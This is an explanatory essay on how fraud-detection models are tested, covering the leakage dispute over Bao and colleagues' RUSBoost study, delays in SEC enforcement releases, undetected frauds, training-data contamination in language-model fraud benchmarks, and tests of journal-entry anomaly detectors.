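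Bao and colleagues used two scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest case, so guessing scores 0.5. The other score, NDCG@k, covers only the k highest-ranked companies, here the top 1% each year. A fraud at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.25 at rank 15. Dividing the total by the total for a perfect ranking gives NDCG@k. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), the researchers' summary of their work, recommends NDCG@k for regulators because they can investigate only a few companies.

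RUSBoost beat the regression on both scores. Its top 1% contained 16 frauds over the six years, against 9 for the regression.

### How Delphi appeared in both training and test data

Many frauds last several years, which creates a risk of leakage. A model trained on a company's fraudulent accounts for 2001 may flag the same company in 2003 because its accounts resemble those in the training data, without having learned anything general about fraud. To address this, Bao and colleagues said that when a fraud covered both training and test years, they relabelled its training years as honest.

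Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that they had not done this for every fraud. Their program matched training years with test years by AAER identifier, but 17 of the 413 AAERs had two identifiers. It treated each of these as two unrelated frauds and left the training years labelled as fraud.

One of the 17 concerned Delphi Corporation, whose AAER covered 2000 to 2004. The dataset had no 2002 entry for Delphi because a debt figure was missing, and the identifier changed after the gap. The table shows the effect on the 2003 test, whose training data ended in 2001.

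| Delphi's accounts | Identifier | Label under the stated rule | Label in the published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (training) | 25041 | Honest | Fraud |
| 2001 (training) | 25041 | Honest | Fraud |
| 2002 | No entry | Not used | Not used |
| 2003 (test) | 25042 | Fraud | Fraud |

The model then flagged Delphi in both 2003 and 2004, which counted as two hits in the published results. According to Walker, it would have flagged neither year without the change of identifier. Ten of the 16 hits came from the 17 affected AAERs.

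Walker restored the original identifiers and reran the researchers' program with no other changes. The hits fell to 9, the same number the published regression had found, so the new method no longer had an advantage at the top of the list.

### The reply and the correction

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) at first defended their results in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, saying they had found no evidence that the issues Walker raised changed their conclusions. They pointed out that Walker had not readjusted the number of trees after changing the labels. When they did so, the model found 10 frauds. Walker (2021) replied in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that one more detected fraud made little difference, and that the regression now had the higher NDCG@k.

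Their stronger argument was that if the public learns of a fraud before the training period ends, an investigator could legitimately use that knowledge, so relabelling those years as honest would discard real information. This is reasonable for frauds in general, but it does not explain these 17 cases, where the identifier changed because the dataset was missing a figure, regardless of when anyone discovered the fraud.

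In August 2022 the researchers published an erratum in which they attributed the problem to a programming error that gave the wrong training labels to about 10% of the frauds spanning both periods. Walker (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, objected that the program worked and that the problem was in the data. The corrected results are below.

| Test years 2003–2008 | RUSBoost, published | Regression, published | RUSBoost, corrected | Regression, corrected |
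|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.723 | about 0.67 |
| NDCG@k, top 1% | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Frauds in the top 1% | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

RUSBoost still ranks companies better overall, as measured by AUC, but it lost its lead on the score its developers had recommended to regulators. It kept a lead of two hits, which Walker disputes. The erratum also stressed that RUSBoost did best in 2003 to 2005. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, noted that the original paper had clearly chosen 2003 to 2008 as its test period. Researchers who change the test period after seeing the results may choose the years in which their model does best.

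Gow argued that the correction overturned the paper's central result, and suggested that the journal retract the paper and perhaps publish a corrected version. Walker asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. Klein (2023) reports in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* that the reviewers thought misconduct had not been definitively established, and that the journal closed the case. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's articles, criticised the inquiry for not examining how the error arose.

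Gow gives much of the credit for uncovering the problem to the journal's policy on sharing data and code. Walker could not have found it from the scores alone, and neither could a regulator who received only a vendor's headline score. The regulator would need a list of the frauds in the test, showing the company, the years affected and the date each fraud became public. It could then check whether any company appeared as a known fraud in both the training and the test data.

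### What the model knew, and when

Restoring the identifiers does not remove all the leakage. Bao and colleagues left a two-year gap, reasoning that a fraud first comes to light after about two years on average. But their labels come from AAERs, which take longer to appear. Bao, Ke and colleagues say in notes accompanying their data that they collected AAERs issued through 2018. A fraud in 2000 that the SEC did not act on until 2006 could therefore help train a model for the 2003 test.

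In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, Walker (2021) examined how long after the fraudulent year the SEC releases an AAER. Among the AAERs Walker checked by hand, the mean and median delays were both four years. Walker then ran the published program with longer gaps.

| Version of the RUSBoost test | Frauds in the top 1% | Precision | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
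| Published, two-year gap | 16 | 4.5% | 7% |
| Erratum, two-year gap | 10 | 2.8% | 4% |
| Published identifiers, three-year gap | 13 | 3.7% | 6% |
| Published identifiers, four-year gap | 8 | 2.3% | 3% |
| Original identifiers, four-year gap | 4 | 1.1% | 2% |
| Random selection | 2.3 on average | 0.7% | 1% |

The top 1% was about 60 companies a year, or roughly 355 over the six years. The recall figures are estimates based on the assumption that fraud was as common in the test years as in the whole dataset, which would mean about 235 known cases.

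A regulator relying on the published figures would expect to investigate about 22 companies for each fraud found. That number rises to about 36 on the corrected figures, and to about 89 in the strictest test, which uses a four-year gap and the original identifiers. If fraud was as common in the test years as in the whole dataset, a random selection of 355 company-years would include four or more frauds about one time in five. The strictest test therefore provides little evidence that the model's top-ranked picks are better than a random selection.

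Even a four-year gap leaves some leakage, because about half of the releases take at least that long. A cleaner design would label a company as fraudulent only if the SEC had published the release before the prediction date. Walker's AAER database did not include release dates, so the thesis could not do this for the full sample.

### Twenty years of simulated screening

The thesis also compared several models over 20 test years, 1993 to 2012, with a four-year gap for every model that Walker retrained. The sample excluded financial companies, so the results do not apply to banks. The top 1% contained about 38 companies a year and the top 10% about 380.

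| Method | Frauds in the top 1% (about 760 company-years) | Frauds in the top 10% (about 7,600) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a newer boosting method, with many financial ratios | 27 | 190 |
| F-score with its original weights | 27 | 180 |
| RUSBoost with 28 raw figures | 16 | 184 |
| Sales growth over four years | 14 | 175 |
| Random selection | about 8 | about 84 |

All the methods beat random selection, but none was far ahead of the others in the top 10%. Picking the companies with the fastest sales growth found 175 frauds, while the most advanced model found 190. At the top 1%, the newer method only equalled the F-score, and no model beat the F-score by a statistically significant margin. A vendor who reports only that its model beats random selection has therefore not shown that the customer needs machine learning.

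The F-score may have had an unfair advantage, because its weights came from data that included some of the years it was tested on. Walker also re-estimated the weights year by year, using only earlier data. That version found 26 frauds in the top 1% even though it had no result for 1993, so the overlap probably explains little of the F-score's success.

A longer list catches more frauds but requires more investigations per fraud found. Roughly 840 of the company-years, or about 1.1%, involved known fraud. The top 1% of company-years ranked by the newer boosting method included about 3% of these frauds, or one for every 28 investigations. The top 10% included about 23%, or one for every 40 investigations. The longer list could be used for a quick first screen, but not to choose companies for full inquiries.

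Results also varied widely from year to year. All 16 of RUSBoost's hits in the top 1% came before 2003, so a regulator who adopted it that year because of its record would have found no misstatements in the top 1% for the next decade.

Improving a model's inputs may help it detect misstatements more than changing its algorithm. *Using machine learning to detect misstatements* (2021) reports that accounting figures do not detect misstatements well on their own, but become important when combined with audit and stock market information.

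### Frauds that nobody caught

AAERs identify only companies the SEC caught, so a company without one may still have misstated its accounts. Gow notes that even Enron, one of the most notorious accounting frauds of this century, was not directly the subject of an AAER, perhaps because it went bankrupt soon after the fraud came to light. The Enron-related release in Bao and colleagues' sample concerns Citigroup, which had helped Enron with its transactions.

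Hidden frauds can distort both precision and recall in a backtest. Suppose the SEC caught one fraud in three, so that there were 470 hidden frauds in 2003 to 2008 in addition to the 235 known ones. The corrected RUSBoost list has 10 known frauds among 355 company-years. If the model is as good at finding hidden frauds as known ones, the list also contains about 20 hidden ones. The backtest counts those 20 as false alarms, so it reports a precision of 2.8% when the true figure is 8.5%. If the list contains no hidden frauds, the precision of 2.8% is right, but the true recall is 1.4%, not 4%. The backtest cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

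The model also trains on these labels, so it may learn to classify companies whose misreporting was missed as honest, as a model trained on the IRS's audit results may. It would then predict which companies the SEC will catch. This could suit a team that looks for cases the SEC can win, but it is a poor basis for telling an auditor that an unflagged company is safe.

Changes in enforcement can also affect the results. Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because they believed regulators had reduced enforcement from about 2009, leaving more frauds undetected. If the SEC brings half as many cases, the measured precision of an unchanged model may fall by half, even if companies commit as much fraud as before.

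Other countries' labels can differ even more. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) tests nine machine learning models on Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022. It counts 6,790 of 48,746 company-years as fraud. That is about 14%, roughly 20 times the rate in the US dataset. The Chinese labels presumably cover a wider range of violations. A model that caught half of the frauds and wrongly flagged 5% of honest companies would have a precision of about 62% at the Chinese rate and 6% at the US rate. Having so many fraudulent years also makes it especially important not to split a repeat offender's frauds between the training and test data.

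### Whether a language model already knows the answer

Leakage is much harder to rule out with a language model. Researchers can limit RUSBoost's training data to 2001 and earlier, but they usually cannot do this with a commercial language model, whose training data may include news stories, court documents and SEC releases. Given Delphi's annual report for 2003, such a model might flag the accounts as suspicious because its training data covered the SEC's 2006 case. Removing the company's name might not help if the model can identify the company from its products or figures.

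Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, built a test from AAERs and companies' original and corrected filings, and tried it on GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models. It has three tasks:

- deciding whether managers correctly explained a change in the company's performance, given both the original and the corrected figures
- deciding whether a passage from the original report would mislead investors
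- classifying a described fraud by type, such as recording revenue too early

Only the second task comes close to what an auditor has to do before anyone knows about a fraud. The first gives the model corrected figures that would not exist yet, and the third gives it a description of the misconduct. All three are useful tests of whether a model understands fraud, but they do not measure how many frauds it would find among thousands of ordinary filings.

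Liu and colleagues also kept only cases with a clearly described scheme that they could trace to the financial reports, whereas real frauds are often less clear. They used DeepSeek to help select and classify the cases, which could favour DeepSeek's models if those models made the same judgements in the test.

The models did poorly at combining the figures, the managers' explanations and the evidence of fraud. Because the SEC's releases are public, some of the models' training data may have included these cases. That would normally have raised their scores, so the poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been.

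Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model on documents that appeared after its training ended. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) used more than 900 financial documents from 2025, covering nine kinds of real-world situation, and say that existing language models had not seen them. This approach is sound for an older model such as GPT-4o, which they tested, but would not work for a model trained in 2026, because its training data could include the documents. Their test also concerns errors in financial documents, not fraud that the SEC has established.

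Testing a model on frauds that became public only after its training ended takes years. If training ended in December 2025, the test should use frauds that were still secret then. If the SEC still takes a median of about four years to issue a release on a fraud, half of the releases on frauds in 2025 accounts will not appear until about 2029 or later. By then, few audit firms will still be using that model. A vendor could save the model's predictions now and check them as cases emerge, which would at least prove that the outcomes were not in its training data.

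*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rarely mistook correct financial statements for wrong ones, but GPT-4 identified the type of error only about half the time. Both models did worse when a statement contained several errors. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these results are weak evidence of how current tools perform.

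### Tests on journal entries

Tests with planted errors avoid the long wait for labels, because the researchers know immediately which entries they changed. Such tests can also avoid most of the leakage in the RUSBoost study. In the study by Gronewald and colleagues, nine of the detectors used no labels. The researchers also fixed the settings before the tests, so nobody could tune a detector to find the planted errors.

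For comparison, the researchers trained a tenth model on the labels. A journal entry has several lines, and if some were in the training data and others in the test data, the model could recognise the entry, as RUSBoost may have recognised Delphi. On the public synthetic ledger, the researchers therefore put all the lines of each entry in the same set. They did not split the entries by date, so the model could learn from errors posted later in the year than the entries it was tested on. That is acceptable for testing which errors a model could find if it had labels, but it does not show how the model would do on next year's ledger.

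Training on labelled errors made a large difference. On the public ledger, the trained model's first 100 entries contained 83 planted errors on average, compared with 40 for the best detector without labels. An audit firm should not expect to match the trained model's result, because it would need hundreds of correctly labelled errors from a similar ledger to train the model.

The best detector also depended on the ledger. One method scores each entry by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the data. On the three smaller client ledgers, it found more planted errors than any other method without labels, with 40, 29 and 42 in its first 100 postings. On the largest ledger it found 34, behind the three detectors whose 98 hits were nearly all of one type. A firm that had tested its tools only on small clients would not have seen that the ranking changed on the largest ledger.

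Results also depend on how far down the list the auditor reads. The nearest-neighbour method found the most errors in the first 1,000 entries of the public ledger, about 215, but an auditor using it would have had to read 4,641 entries to reach the first payment that settled an unrelated transaction. A much simpler method, which scores each field by how rare its value is, found only 67 errors in its first 1,000 entries but had found at least one error of each of the eight types by entry 1,386. A firm that expects its staff to review 1,000 entries should ask for results for the first 1,000.

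Test data can also leak into a language model's training. A model is unlikely to have trained on the private client ledger used by Kadir and colleagues, but a newer one might have trained on a public synthetic ledger and its answers. Private data reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot repeat tests that use them.

### Why a good company score does not validate a journal tool

Research on company-level fraud models such as RUSBoost is not direct evidence that a vendor's ledger-search software works, because that software scores individual journal entries rather than whole companies.

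Suppose a company with 200,000 journal entries inflates its profit by recording $20 million of false sales in a single entry. Its customers' unpaid bills grow much faster than its sales, so a company-level model correctly flags the company. The auditor still has to find the entry, and a journal-entry detector might rank it 150,000th most suspicious if the finance director used an ordinary account and posted it at an ordinary time. A backtest of the company-level model would count this case as a success even though the journal-entry detector failed.

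Conversely, suppose an employee steals $40,000 through a series of odd postings, and the journal detector ranks those postings highest. The theft is far too small to affect the company's ratios, and the SEC would probably never issue an AAER about it. A company-level backtest would therefore record the accounts as honest and count any flag as a false alarm.

Even the scores are not comparable, because an AUC of 0.72 for identifying companies with misstatements does not measure how many false entries a detector would find in a ledger. The best evidence for a tool that checks journal entries would come from testing it on the ledgers of companies that actually misstated their accounts, with the false entries identified by investigators. The developers should not have used any of those companies to build the tool, and the ledgers should contain all the ordinary entries so that the test produces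 a realistic number of false alarms. Audit firms and regulators may have such ledgers from past investigations, but no published test on a collection of them has been found.
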